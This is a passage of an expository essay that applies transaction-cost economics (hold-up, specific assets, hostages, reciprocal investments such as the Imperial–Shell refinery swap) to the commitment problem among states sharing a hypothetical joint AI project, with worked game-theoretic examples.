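# Mutual Hostages and Reciprocal Investments in Joint AI Projects

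## The commitment problem in a joint AI project

Mutual hostages are valuable things that each party to an agreement puts at risk, so that any party that breaks its promise loses something. Rulers once gave their own children as hostages. In the 1980s, economists used the idea to explain how firms make large investments together even when they cannot fully trust each other or the courts. Hostages address the commitment problem, in which every party would gain from cooperating but each holds back because it cannot be sure the others will keep their word once the expensive part is over.

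The commitment problem is severe in a joint AI project, in which several states or companies (its members) develop advanced AI together and share control of it. Among states, such projects are still mostly proposals, including plans for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In a hypothetical project with four member states, one supplies chips, a second hosts the site and supplies electricity, a third supplies data, and a fourth supplies researchers.

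### What goes in, what comes out

Training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, a site with buildings, cooling and enough power to run them, large amounts of text and other data, and people who know how to combine all this. The results are the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the finished system can do, and a body of methods (code, recipes and know-how). Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the researchers carry much of the method in their heads.

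A company that abandons such an agreement at home can expect to be sued, and a court can seize its property. States face much weaker enforcement. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court at a glance*, the Court may hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, because states are sovereign and free to choose how they settle their disputes. The United Nations treaty register lists just over seventy states that have accepted it in advance, well under half of the organisation's members. If a state loses a case and ignores the judgment, the Court cannot seize its property. The winner may turn to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action, and these include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Companies that join a project are easier to sue, but their governments can change the law, stop their exports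 or order them to withdraw.

Powell (2006), a political scientist who studies the causes of war, describes the commitment problem between states in general. No government has authority over states, so they may be unable to bind themselves to keep an agreement, and they may also have reasons to break it.

### Specific assets and hold-up

The members' inability to bind themselves matters most after one of them has paid for something it cannot easily use elsewhere. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, describes specific assets as those that an owner cannot move to another use or user without losing productive value. Kitchen cabinets cut to fit one room, for example, cost thousands, but a neighbour would pay little for them. In the imaginary project, the host state's power lines, substation and cooling plant, all built in a remote valley for a single data centre, are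 specific assets. So is the engineers' familiarity with that one installation. Other buyers want the chips, so they are less specific than the buildings around them. Williamson points out that specificity is partly a design choice, since the parties can choose a more standard version that performs worse.

A specific asset exposes its owner to hold-up, in which a partner demands better terms once the investment is in place and the owner cannot leave without a loss. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The purchase cost, spread over the life of the press, is $4,000 a day and running it costs $1,500, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher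 can claim that the newspaper business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500. The owner will accept, because the alternative is no better, and the publisher gains nearly $2,000 a day at the owner's expense. If there were no second publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day and save the $1,500 in running costs. The first publisher could then push the rent down to $2,500 and extract $3,000 a day.

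Whether a partner will stay depends on its staying value, S, which is what it expects from remaining in the relationship, and its exit value, X, which is what it would have if it left. In this example, the press owner's S is $5,500 a day and its X is $3,500, both before running costs. The publisher can extract the difference, $2,000 a day.

Suppose the chip state has installed its chips in the host state's valley, expects benefits worth $12 billion from staying, and could get $6 billion by shipping the chips home and using them there. The host can raise its demands by almost $6 billion before the chip state does better to leave. Unlike the publisher, who cannot forbid the press owner to remove the press, the host government can ban the export of the chips. The value of leaving then falls towards zero, and the host can demand nearly the whole $12 billion. Klein and colleagues note that their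 reasoning clearly applies to private investors in politically unstable countries.

A member with a large gap between S and X therefore has a strong reason to stay, which will reassure its partners. The partners can also infer from the gap how much they can extract from that member.

### Many partners before, few after

Shopping around before signing a contract is not enough to prevent hold-up, as Williamson explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many suppliers may compete for the contract at first, and competition keeps the terms fair. This remains true if the winner makes no specialised investment, because rivals can replace it on equal terms at any time. But if the winner invests in durable, specialised equipment or skills, it gains an advantage over the losing bidders, and neither buyer nor supplier then has a good alternative to the other. Williamson calls this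 change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

An investment made for one partnership usually binds both sides. The supplier cannot sell its special equipment to anyone else at a good price, and the buyer cannot get the same item on good terms from a supplier that lacks the equipment. Much of this dependence also develops without any decision to invest. People learn on the job, develop a common shorthand and find out whom to call when something breaks, and all of this loses its value if the partnership ends.

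In the imaginary project, the chip state could at first have chosen among several countries with spare power and cheap land. Three years later, after the host has laid the grid connection and the two engineering teams have tuned the chips to the building, the host is the only serious candidate. The host is stuck too, since it has a half-paid substation in a valley where nobody else wants electricity. If a new generation of chips then requires a costly refit, both would gain from it, but each would like the other to pay. Williamson expects losses in such situations, either because the partners haggle at length or because one of them sees an improvement and doesn't mention it, to avoid the haggling.

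Critics have complained that his argument takes too dark a view of people. He replies that he assumes only that some people exploit their partners some of the time, and that outsiders can rarely tell in advance who they are. He also grants that partnerships survive greater strain when the individuals in them trust each other. His reply applies quite well to states, perhaps better than to firms, because an official who gives an honest assurance may leave office before it must be honoured.

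### Three fears

A member of a joint project may fear that a partner will raise its price, leave with the results, or stop contributing while still taking its share. People often treat these as a single problem of trust, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Raising the price is hold-up, and any member whose contribution the others cannot quickly replace can try it. In the printing example, the press owner can also do it by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs and asking for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues observe that even a watertight contract does not prevent this. Pulling out the press would be illegal, but a newspaper that misses its editions loses so much in the first days that the threat works anyway. A host state that announced a grid fault in the last month of a training run would be in the same position as the press owner.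 Governments openly make such threats to each other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, distinguishes negotiating a new deal from renegotiating an old one, in which a state threatens to return to noncooperation unless its partners improve the terms. His leading example is the threat of trade war among rich countries, most often made by the United States.

Fear of hold-up costs money even if no hold-up occurs. Klein and colleagues expect the publisher to pay for standby presses that would otherwise be a waste, and expect both sides to invest less in anything that ties them to each other. In a joint AI project, the equivalent would be four states each maintaining a spare national data centre and keeping their best people at home, which would defeat much of the purpose of pooling.

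A member that leaves a joint AI project can take a copy of the weights, whereas a publisher who leaves a printing deal cannot take a copy of the press. Suppose that the research state expects 20 from staying. Halfway through training, leaving would bring it 8, because a half-trained model and a team without chips are worth little. Once training ends, it can copy the weights, and if it has enough chips at home to run them, leaving might bring 25. Leaving is then worth more than staying, although nobody has quarrelled and no terms have changed. The specific assets that held the project together during construction also do much less to keep members in, since the valley and its substation are no longer the only way to get what the members wanted.

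Reducing the risk of departure increases the risk of hold-up, and vice versa. A rule that makes leaving less attractive lowers X for everyone, which discourages a partner from running off with the weights. But it also widens the gap that a greedy partner can exploit, because a member that would lose too much by leaving has to accept worse terms.

The third danger is moral hazard, which arises when a partner does less than it promised because the others cannot easily see what it does. In *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, a review of Williamson's book, Alchian and Woodward (1988) complain that he does not separate moral hazard clearly from hold-up. They expect it where resources are "plastic", meaning that their user can legitimately choose among many uses, and where monitoring is expensive. A steel mill can do little except make steel, so its absent owners need not worry much. The staff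 of a drug laboratory can work on a safe, dull project or on a long shot, and the owners will struggle to say whether they chose well. Cash is also very plastic, but it poses less of a problem because it is easy to track.

The same test applies to the inputs of an AI project. The members can meter electricity and count chips, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the research state sent its best people or whether the data state held back its most useful records. Alchian and Woodward remark that large physical investments are vulnerable to hold-up but can be almost immune to moral hazard. The main risk for the host state and the chip state is therefore hold-up over price, while every member has reason to monitor the laboratory's effort. Alchian and Woodward stress that even honest partners end up in costly disputes, because they disagree about what happened and about what they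 would have agreed to had they foreseen it.

Military alliances have similar problems. The reading notes at adambrown.info on Lake (1996), *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, list shirking, abandonment and hold-up among the ways allies exploit each other. They also list entrapment, in which one ally starts a war and drags in the rest. The comparison is weakest for abandonment, because a departing ally takes nothing comparable to a finished model.

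### Other remedies, and where they fail between states

A contract can state what each partner owes and what happens if it defaults, but Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything that will need settling. Enforcement is also slow, even where courts are strong. Klein and colleagues cite the American manufacturer Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and whose lawsuits they were still discussing nearly three years later. The possibility of going to court at least limits how far a threat between firms can go, but that limit is missing for states that have not consented to a court's jurisdiction.

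A merger puts the specific assets under one owner, who has no reason to hold himself up. Klein and colleagues expect firms to choose it more often as assets become more specific, and some states have done something similar. Rector (2009), in *Federations*, argues that states federate when they want close cooperation but see that a looser organisation would leave some of them open to extortion by their partners. The price is high. In Lake's account, the expected cost of being exploited falls as relations between states move from alliance towards empire, while the cost of governing rises. Williamson adds a reason why the weaker side should hesitate. An acquiring firm may promise to leave its new division alone except where interference benefits both, but it controls the accounts, and nothing makes the promise enforce itself. It is hard to imagine the United States and China merging anything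 for the sake of a data centre. (Joint ownership, in which an asset works only with every owner's consent, is a different device.)

Reputation deters cheating because a firm that cheats loses later orders, and a state that cheats can expect its partners to retaliate in kind. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, which two rivals may leave alone because each could shoot down the other's. This works only if states care enough about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other, and it fails if a single act of cheating is worth more than all later cooperation. In Fearon's model, the longer states expect to live with an agreement, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason each has to hold out for favourable terms at the start, which may delay the agreement. A joint AI project, with large stakes and a division of benefits that could last for decades, seems prone to that kind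 of delay.

Outside enforcement relies on a third party to punish whoever defects. The state does this for firms, but only another state could do it for a joint project between governments, and one strong enough to punish a project member with advanced AI will usually have its own interests in the outcome.

Klein and colleagues also briefly mention contract terms that directly penalize the party that misbehaves, such as a bond. A hostage is similar to a bond. In a dictionary of law and economics, Parisi (2017) describes it as something valuable to the party that gives it but of little or no value to the party that takes it. It discourages a member from leaving without requiring a court to order anyone to stay. If a member values the hostage it gave at K, it stays as long as S is at least X minus K. The research state, which would gain 20 from staying and 25 from leaving with the weights,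 would need to have given a hostage that it valued at 5 or more.

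## What makes a hostage work

A hostage is something its giver values and will lose if the giver breaks a promise, but not otherwise. It can be a person, a sum of money, a building or a secret. It doesn't have to be useful to the party that receives it, though its usefulness affects how well it works.

In economics, a hostage is usually something a party offers, rather than something a stronger party seizes. The giver offers it because its partners doubt its word and it cannot otherwise get what it wants from them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the man will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence,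 but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. He can make it credible by confessing to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing something of the kind in the kidnapper's presence.

### The stay condition

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives the size of hostage needed from a simple two-player game. The trustor decides whether to trust the trustee, which then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. In the imaginary project, the chip state is the trustor and the research state is the trustee. If the chip state keeps its chips at home, the project never starts, and each state gets 8 from its own national programme. If it ships the chips and the research state stays, each gets 20. If the research state instead leaves with the weights, it gets 25 and the chip state gets 2.

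Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once the chips are in place, the research state gets 20 if it stays and 25 if it leaves, so it leaves. The chip state foresees this and keeps its chips at home, which gives it 8 instead of 2. Both end up with 8, although both could have had 20.

Raub's Hostage Game adds a first move in which the trustee may post a hostage. The trustor sees whether it has done so, and then they play as before. The trustee loses the hostage only if the trustor trusts it and it abuses that trust. Suppose the research state posts something that it values at 7. Leaving would now bring it 25 minus 7, or 18, so it prefers to stay and take 20. The chip state can foresee this, so it ships the chips. The research state therefore gets 20 if it posts the hostage and 8 if it doesn't, so it posts the hostage voluntarily. A hostage worth only 3 to it would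 not work, because leaving would still bring it 22.

Raub writes R for the trustee's payoff from honouring trust and T for its payoff from abusing it. A hostage worth K to the trustee secures cooperation if K is greater than T minus R, which here is 5. R is the staying value S and T is the exit value X, so this is the same as the stay condition except when K equals T minus R. In that case Raub's trustee has no preference, while under the stay condition it is assumed to stay.

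The research state never permanently loses its hostage in this game, because the prospect of losing it is enough to deter a breach. The result also depends on the chip state being willing to refuse to ship chips without a hostage. Otherwise, the research state would post nothing and leave with the weights. Raub assumes that both players know all the payoffs and that some institution ensures the hostage is lost after a breach. In a joint project between states, the members would have to build that institution themselves.

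### Limits on size

The simple game does not limit the size of the hostage. A trustee that intends to keep its word could pledge everything it owns without losing anything, since it will get it all back. Raub finds this implausible because real hostages tend to be modest. For example, an employer that pays for training may require an employee who leaves early to repay some of the cost, but rarely an enormous sum.

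He explains the ceiling by adding the chance that an honest trustee loses its hostage through bad luck. Suppose that outside spies might steal the weights, and that the partners would blame the research state and take its hostage. If the chance of this is one in five, honesty brings 20 minus a fifth of K (leaving aside any other damage from the theft), while betrayal brings 25 minus all of K. The hostage must now exceed 6.25 to deter the research state from betrayal, but stay below 60, because above that the research state would rather forgo the project and take its 8. If the chance is one in two, the range narrows to between 10 and 24. Above about 70 per cent, no hostage works, because any hostage large enough to deter betrayal is larger than an honest member would risk.

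Posting a hostage also has drawbacks for the giver, whatever happens later. Raub lists the expense of drafting and monitoring the arrangement, the loss of the asset's use in the meantime, and the risk that the holder will not return it. The giver also loses flexibility, as when an employee buys a house near a new job and the employer then abandons the policies it promised when hiring him. In Raub's example, the employee tolerates the change because leaving would mean moving again.

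The research state would be in a similar position. A hostage worth 7 lowers its exit value from 25 to 18, so its partners could cut its share from 20 to just over 18 and it would still do better to stay. This risk of hold-up is one reason for partners to exchange hostages.

### Williamson's model of the hostage and the price

Raub's trustee wants to break its promise because cheating is profitable. In ordinary trade, a buyer may also back out because it has lost its own customers, and someone then has to bear the cost of the equipment the supplier bought for the order. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) uses hostages to deal with this problem, and his 1985 book sets out the full model.

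A buyer orders a product in the first period and decides in the second whether to take it. The supplier can make it with either of two technologies. The general-purpose technology needs no specialised investment, so the supplier can redeploy everything if the order falls through. The special-purpose technology has a lower running cost, v, but part of the investment, F, is worthless outside this relationship. When placing the order, the buyer does not know what the product will be worth to it, and every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely.

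Suppose the product is worth at most $100 a unit. The general-purpose technology costs $60 a unit. The special one costs $30 a unit to run, plus $10 that the supplier must spend in advance and cannot recover. Williamson's benchmark is a single firm that both makes and sells the product. Once it had spent the $10, that firm would produce whenever the product turned out to be worth more than $30, and would gain $14.50 on average after subtracting the $10. With the general-purpose technology, it would produce only when the product was worth more than $60, and would gain $8 on average.

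He then compares three contracts between separate firms. He assumes that many suppliers compete at the outset, so each accepts any contract on which it expects to break even.

In the first contract, the buyer pays for the specialised equipment and lends it to the lowest bidder, who charges $30 a unit. This gives exactly the same result as the single firm, but the buyer must be able to move the equipment to another supplier, so it would work for the dies that shape a metal part but not for a substation.

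In the second contract, the supplier buys the equipment, and the buyer pays only if it takes delivery. The supplier must recover the $10 from completed orders, so the price p satisfies p = v + F/(1 − p), where money is measured in units of $100 and 1 − p is the probability that the buyer takes delivery. This gives a price of $50. The buyer therefore cancels whenever the product is worth less than $50 to it, even when it is worth $40 and would cost only $30 more to make.

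In the third contract, the buyer also posts a hostage. If it cancels, it loses something it values at K, and the supplier receives a fraction a of that value. Because cancelling would cost the buyer K, it now takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than m = p − K. The supplier breaks even at p = v + (F − m·a·K)/(1 − m). If the hostage equals the unrecoverable investment (K = F) and the supplier gets its full value (a = 1), the price falls to v + F, or $40. The buyer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than $30, just as the single firm would. It will sometimes pay $40 for a product worth $35, because losing $5 is better than losing $10 by cancelling. The deal is still efficient because the product costs only $30 to make once the investment has been made.

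The numbers for the example are below. The third row uses Williamson's formula with a = 0 because the hostage is worth nothing to the supplier.

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer takes delivery above | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | $60 | $60 | $8.00 |
| Special technology, no hostage | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Special technology, $10 hostage, worthless to the supplier | $45.50 | $35.50 | $10.80 |
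| Special technology, $10 hostage, fully valued by the supplier | $40 | $30 | $14.50 |

The buyer gets the whole benefit of a good hostage, because competition leaves the supplier breaking even under every contract. The buyer therefore has a reason to offer one when it signs, though it would later prefer to have pledged less. Williamson adds that two customers who order the same quantity may properly pay different prices if only one has posted a hostage. He criticises readings of American price-discrimination law that would treat the difference as unfair.

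In the joint project, the host state would be the supplier and its substation the unrecoverable investment. If the chip state pledged a sum equal to that investment, the host could build without raising its electricity price to cover the risk that the chips never arrive. Few states have the land and power for such a site, so the host would probably keep some of the gain, and in that respect the comparison is loose.

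### Ugly princesses and collateral

Williamson gives several reasons for caution about using money as a hostage, although his result seems to favor it because it is worth as much to the taker as to the giver. A supplier that will keep the deposit after a cancellation has a motive to cause one. It may withhold information or do the bare minimum the contract requires, and the buyer will find this hard to prove. The supplier may also claim to have spent $10 on special equipment when it spent $4, and then use a technicality to keep a $10 deposit. Even an honest supplier can use gaps in the contract to haggle.

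His answer to a contrived breach is the "ugly princess". A king who loves two daughters equally and must send one to a foreign court as security does better to send the ugly one. Losing her would hurt him just as much, but his counterpart is less tempted to keep her. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives a plainer version of the argument. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month. If he pays a deposit, the seller may keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the buyer has a reason to refuse delivery and keep the money. If the buyer hands over his son, who is precious to him and useless to the seller, this gives him more reason to perform without giving the seller more reason to cheat.

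Parisi defines a hostage as something worth little or nothing to the taker, which describes the princess. Collateral is a hostage that the taker also values, so it compensates the victim, which the princess does not. In the third row of the table, where there is no compensation, the buyer cancels 36 per cent of the time because the product turned out to be worth too little. Each cancellation costs the buyer $10 that benefits nobody, and it gains less than it would with no hostage. Williamson recommends the ugly princess only for sorting good customers from bad where cancellations are negligible.

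The choice therefore depends on how often an honest member would forfeit. If members almost always forfeit because they cheated, a hostage that is useless to the taker is safer. If honest failure is common, the partners need compensation and must guard against contrived breaches in some other way. Raub reaches a similar conclusion in a version of his game that includes bad luck. When the risk of an accident is small, the hostage only needs to bind the trustee, but when the risk is large, the trustor also needs to receive something. In an AI project, a missed training deadline could easily be an honest failure, while an unauthorised copy of the weights on a member's own servers is much less likely to be one.

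Experiments suggest that compensation matters to people as well. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, combined a game-theoretic model with an empirical test of several scenarios. In a later survey, Raub groups their results with those of Snijders and of Snijders and Buskens, and concludes that hostages with positive compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. The simplest version of the theory would not predict this, since a hostage large enough to bind the trustee should reassure the trustor even without compensation. A likely explanation is that people do not fully rely on their partner to calculate correctly, and want compensation if he does not. Raub also mentions work by Vieth on people who treat the offer of a hostage as a kindness and reciprocate. A token pledge might therefore build some trust, but it would be rash to rely on this when a partner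 could gain a frontier model through betrayal.

### Binding and signalling

A hostage can also reveal what kind of partner the giver is. In Raub's extended game, some trustees are reliable because they have no opportunity to abuse trust, but the trustor cannot tell them apart from those who do. An employee who moves house to be near a new job may show that he expects no offers from other employers. Moving would hurt him more if he did expect offers, because it would weaken his position in bargaining with those employers.

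Suppose the chip state does not know whether the research state has enough chips at home to run a stolen model. It asks the research state to move its senior researchers and their families to the valley. A research state without the chips has no rival programme and would lose 2 by moving them. One with the chips and a secret rival programme would lose 15, because the programme would stall. Either would lose another 3 if it left the project, because some of the researchers would refuse to come home. The state without the chips would get 20 minus 2, or 18, by agreeing, well above the 8 it gets by declining. The state with the secret programme could agree, steal the weights and get 25, but its losses of 15 and 3 would leave it with 7, which is less than the 8 it gets by declining. Only a state without a secret programme would therefore agree, so the chip state can trust a research state that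 does.

The hostage in this example is worth 3, which is too little to bind anyone, since binding requires more than 5. It works as a signal because offering it costs some partners more than others, and Raub shows that signalling in his model requires such a difference. Williamson similarly distinguishes between screening partners before the contract and bonding them after it. The distinction between signalling and binding matters when circumstances change. A signal is evidence about a partner at the time it posts the hostage, and a state that has no chips this year can buy them next year. A binding hostage still reduces the value of leaving by K, though K may no longer be large enough to bind.

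Many hostages both bind the giver and compensate the other party. Raub notes that employers often pay a new employee's moving costs and require repayment if he leaves within two or three years. This discourages him from leaving and compensates the employer if he does. Raub suggests extending the rule to payments for travel between the old home and the new job, which would give the employee a further reason to move.

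### Cases that test the definition

A hostage can fail because the taker misjudges its value. Friedman retells the story of John Marshal, a minor English baron who held Newbury Castle in the twelfth-century civil war between King Stephen and Matilda. Marshal asked Stephen for a three-day truce and promised to surrender if no relief came. Stephen agreed on condition that Marshal hand over his second son, William. Marshal used the truce to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who later governed England as regent. The source is a biography of William written shortly after his death, so some details may be embellished.

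Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated the boy's worth to his father. In terms of the stay condition, this means Marshal's K was smaller than his gain from keeping the castle. Marshal may instead have loved his son but judged that Stephen would not kill him. A hostage worth 10 to its giver, who thinks there is only a one in five chance of losing it, deters no more than a hostage worth 2 that is sure to be lost. As Friedman points out, Stephen had nothing to gain from the killing once Marshal had deceived him. Whether such a threat is believable depends largely on who holds the hostage.

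Givers also have a reason to exaggerate K, so partners in a joint project would do better to ask for chips or money, whose value they can check against a market price, than for pledges of national prestige. They should also ask who would bear the loss. Friedman compares Marshal's story with the Norse myth in which the god Tyr puts his hand in the wolf Fenrir's mouth to guarantee the gods' promise to free the wolf from a fetter. The gods break the promise and the wolf bites off the hand. Friedman says the wolf underestimated how badly the gods wanted him bound, but it also matters that all the gods benefited while only Tyr lost a hand. A government that pledged a private company's chips might be similarly ready to forfeit them.

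A deposit in escrow, which a neutral third party holds until the contract ends, fits the definition easily. Its effect depends on where the money goes after a breach. If it goes to the injured partner, it is collateral, and that partner may be tempted to contrive a breach. To avoid this, the members might agree to send a forfeited deposit to an outside government. Schelling's example of a house buyer shows that such a recipient can be persuaded to give up its claim. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

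The research state could do something similar. Suppose that it has pledged 7, payable to the outside government if it leaves. It offers that government 2 for a waiver and says that it will otherwise stay. The government has reason to accept, since it would get nothing if the research state stayed. The research state then leaves and ends up with 23, more than the 20 it would get by staying. The chip state could not be bought off this way, because it would lose 18 from the departure and the research state would gain only 5. Schelling suggests spreading the bet among many people, which makes it hard to reach them all, and he imagines institutions whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Another solution is to destroy the forfeited asset, as long as the custodian cannot be bribed.

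Files are the hardest case because they can be copied, and they make up much of what an AI project produces. Suppose the data state hands over a copy of its best dataset as security and keeps the original. If its partners delete their copy after a breach, the data state loses nothing, so K is zero and the file is not a hostage. If the data state gives up its only copy, K may be large, but its partners would have to be sure it had kept no other copy, which is very hard to prove.

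A file can serve as a hostage if its value lies in its secrecy, because the partners can threaten to publish it. But a partner that can read the file already has the information it wanted, so the data state suffers part of the loss before anyone has broken a promise. The partner also cannot return what it has read, so it could go on making demands long after the project ended. Encrypting the file and dividing the key among several custodians would reduce both problems, but the data state would still have to trust the custodians not to combine their parts.

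## Hostages in both directions: theory and evidence from firms

A hostage protects only the party that takes it. If the research state posts one, the chip state can count on the research state to stay, but the research state has no assurance about the chip state. Every member of a joint project needs assurance about the others. To provide it, the partners can exchange hostages, or each can invest in something that would lose most of its value without the other. These reciprocal specific investments act as hostages even though nobody hands anything over.

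To see why one hostage is not enough, suppose training has finished and both the chip state and the research state have a copy of the weights and could run the model at home. If both stay in the project, each gets 20. If only one leaves, it gets 25 and its partner gets 2. If both leave, each gets 8, the same as from a national programme. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by leaving whatever the other does, so both leave and get 8 instead of 20.

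Suppose the research state alone posts a hostage, which it values at 7. Leaving would bring it 18 if the chip state stays and 1 if the chip state leaves, so it stays in either case. The chip state has posted nothing and still gains by leaving, so it leaves, and the research state ends up with 2. The research state can foresee this and will refuse to post the hostage, since it can get 8 by staying out of the project.

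The table gives one state's payoffs for hostages of different sizes. A state that leaves always forfeits its hostage, and nobody else gains from it. If both states post hostages of 7, each does better by staying whatever the other does, so both stay and each gets 20.

| Member's hostage | Partner stays: member stays / leaves | Partner leaves: member stays / leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 25 | 2 / 8 |
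| 5.5 | 20 / 19.5 | 2 / 2.5 |
| 7 | 20 / 18 | 2 / 1 |

### Conditions for a working exchange

In Raub's one-sided game, a hostage worth slightly more than 5 was enough, but it isn't enough when both sides are tempted to leave. A member with a hostage of 5.5 will stay if it expects its partner to stay, but will leave if it expects its partner to leave, because being left behind is so costly. Two members with hostages of that size may stay for years and then both leave after a rumour. Each hostage must therefore exceed both the gain from leaving when the partner stays (25 minus 20, or 5) and the gain from leaving when the partner also leaves (8 minus 2, or 6). The second figure matters most when the member left behind would fare very badly.

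Sending forfeited hostages to the partner does not lower this threshold, but it helps the victim. If a state receives the full value of its partner's hostage when the partner leaves, it would end up with 2 plus 7, or 9, which is more than it would have had without the project.

Each state's hostage also has to match that state's own temptation to leave, so the two hostages need not be equal. If the chip state had enough spare chips to get 30 by leaving, it would have to post more than 10, while 7 would still be enough for the research state. Two equal hostages of 7 would bind only the research state and leave it worse off than if neither state had posted anything, even though they would look fair.

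Timing also matters, because whoever posts first is briefly in the position of the research state that posted alone. Partners using deposits can easily solve this by agreeing that neither deposit counts until both have arrived. But a state cannot take back a half-built substation, so partners who rely on specific investments would do better to make them in small matching steps.

Even a well-designed exchange has to be worth joining once each member allows for the costs and risks of posting a deposit. If each partner holds the other's money, either can contrive a breach to keep it, though the victim can then keep the other's deposit in return. That should discourage deliberate fraud, but after an honest disagreement both sides could lose their deposits.

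### Two oil companies and two refineries

Williamson describes how two firms can each build capacity to serve the other, without either holding the other's property. Suppose a supplier enlarges its plant to serve one big customer. He calls the extra capacity a dedicated asset, because the supplier would not have built it without the prospect of that customer's orders. If the customer leaves, the supplier can sell the extra output only at distress prices. The customer could post a bond, but the supplier might contrive to keep it. Instead, the customer can enlarge its own plant to make something the supplier will buy. If either firm stops buying, the other does too, and both have idle capacity.

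His main example is a Canadian agreement, signed in 1963, under which Imperial Oil supplied Shell with petroleum products in the Maritimes, on the Atlantic coast, and received products from Shell in Montreal. Such a swap can make sense where refineries have to be large to run at low cost and each region has room for only a few. The two companies also have to sell interchangeable products, and each needs a brand that customers value outside its home region.

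These facts explain why rivals would buy from each other, but not why they would swap. Companies often say swaps avoid hauling products in both directions across the country, but Williamson points out that ordinary one-way sales would save the same transport. If transport were all that mattered, the companies could trade through a central exchange without caring who the other party was. He infers that a long-term swap between two particular companies protects the capacity each has built for the other.

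We can extend the model from the previous section to cover the swap. Let w be what a unit of the product is worth to the firm that buys it, and let p and v again be the price and the running cost. A firm gains w − p on the unit it buys and p − v on the unit it sells, so the price cancels out and its total gain is w − v. The one-way buyer without a hostage stopped when w fell below the price, but a firm in a two-way trade continues as long as w is above the running cost, which is efficient.

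If w is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − v)²/2 − F, where F is the unrecoverable investment. With the figures of the earlier example, including a running cost of $30, each firm gains $14.50 on average, the same as the single firm. The swap does as well as a perfect money hostage without giving either firm a deposit to confiscate.

The result depends on both firms having invested. Suppose one of them uses the general-purpose technology, which costs $60 a unit to run. It will want to stop trading whenever the product is worth less than $60, while its partner will want to continue unless the value falls below $30. They will disagree about 30 per cent of the time. Williamson notes that equal investment is sufficient for the two to agree but not necessary. The firm with the higher running cost would make the same choices as its partner if its customers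 always valued the product at $30 more than its partner's customers did.

He also assumes that demand in the two regions rises and falls together. If the product were worth $80 in Montreal and only $20 in the Maritimes, Imperial, which buys in Montreal, would gain $50 a unit from the swap, while Shell, which buys in the Maritimes, would lose $10 and want to stop. A swap therefore protects the partners much better against changes that affect both of them than against a change that affects only one.

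### Hostage or cartel?

Competition authorities saw these swaps differently. The United States Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the largest oil companies in 1973, arguing that exchanges helped make the companies dependent on one another, which let them behave like a cartel. An eight-volume Canadian inquiry published in 1981 reached a similar view and printed the kind of company documents that outsiders rarely see.

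A Gulf Oil paper compared the industry to a card game in which companies had to pay an "ante" by investing in refining, distribution and sales. According to the inquiry, companies that had not made these investments either received no supplies or got them on worse terms. Imperial complained that Shell was growing too fast in the Maritimes with products from Imperial's own plant. When the two renegotiated in 1972, Imperial added a price penalty if Shell grew faster than normal, and generally barred Shell from buying supplies for the Maritimes from anyone else.

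Williamson interprets the entry fee as a hostage. A buyer that has invested nothing can walk away without losing anything, so the supplier charges it more, just as the buyer in the earlier example paid $50 without a hostage and $40 with one. In his account, the limits on growth served a similar purpose. If Shell had grown large enough in the Maritimes, it could have built its own refinery there and ended the swap. If it had found another supplier, it could have bargained with each by threatening to switch to the other. In terms of the stay condition, Imperial was trying to stop Shell's exit value from rising.

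The documents fit both readings, since a cartel would also want to keep newcomers out and limit its members' growth. The investment does not settle the question either. Williamson distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts meant to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which are acts a firm takes alone to get ahead of its rivals. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investment, and he concedes that a swap may serve both purposes. He finds the efficiency reading more convincing when the swap is long-term, takes up a large share of each plant's capacity, and involves quantities that are small relative to the output a plant needs to run efficiently. He also reports an allegation, which the companies denied, that oil companies in California used swaps to hide the true value of crude oil from public land.

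A joint AI project among leading companies would invite the same suspicion, particularly if it limited what members could build outside it. Its founders could answer that suspicion more easily if each limit protected a specific investment.

Reciprocal trade is not always an exchange of hostages. Most of the 163 executives who answered an American survey in 1963 said that their firms favoured their own customers only when price, quality and delivery were equal. Williamson applies his argument only where both sides have put specialised assets at risk. If the chip state sold the host ordinary processors and bought ordinary electricity from it, each could replace the other within months.

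### Deep dependence and equal dependence

Two partners can both depend heavily on a relationship without depending on it equally. Gulati and Sytch (2007) call the sum of the partners' dependence on each other "joint dependence" and the difference between their levels of dependence "dependence asymmetry".

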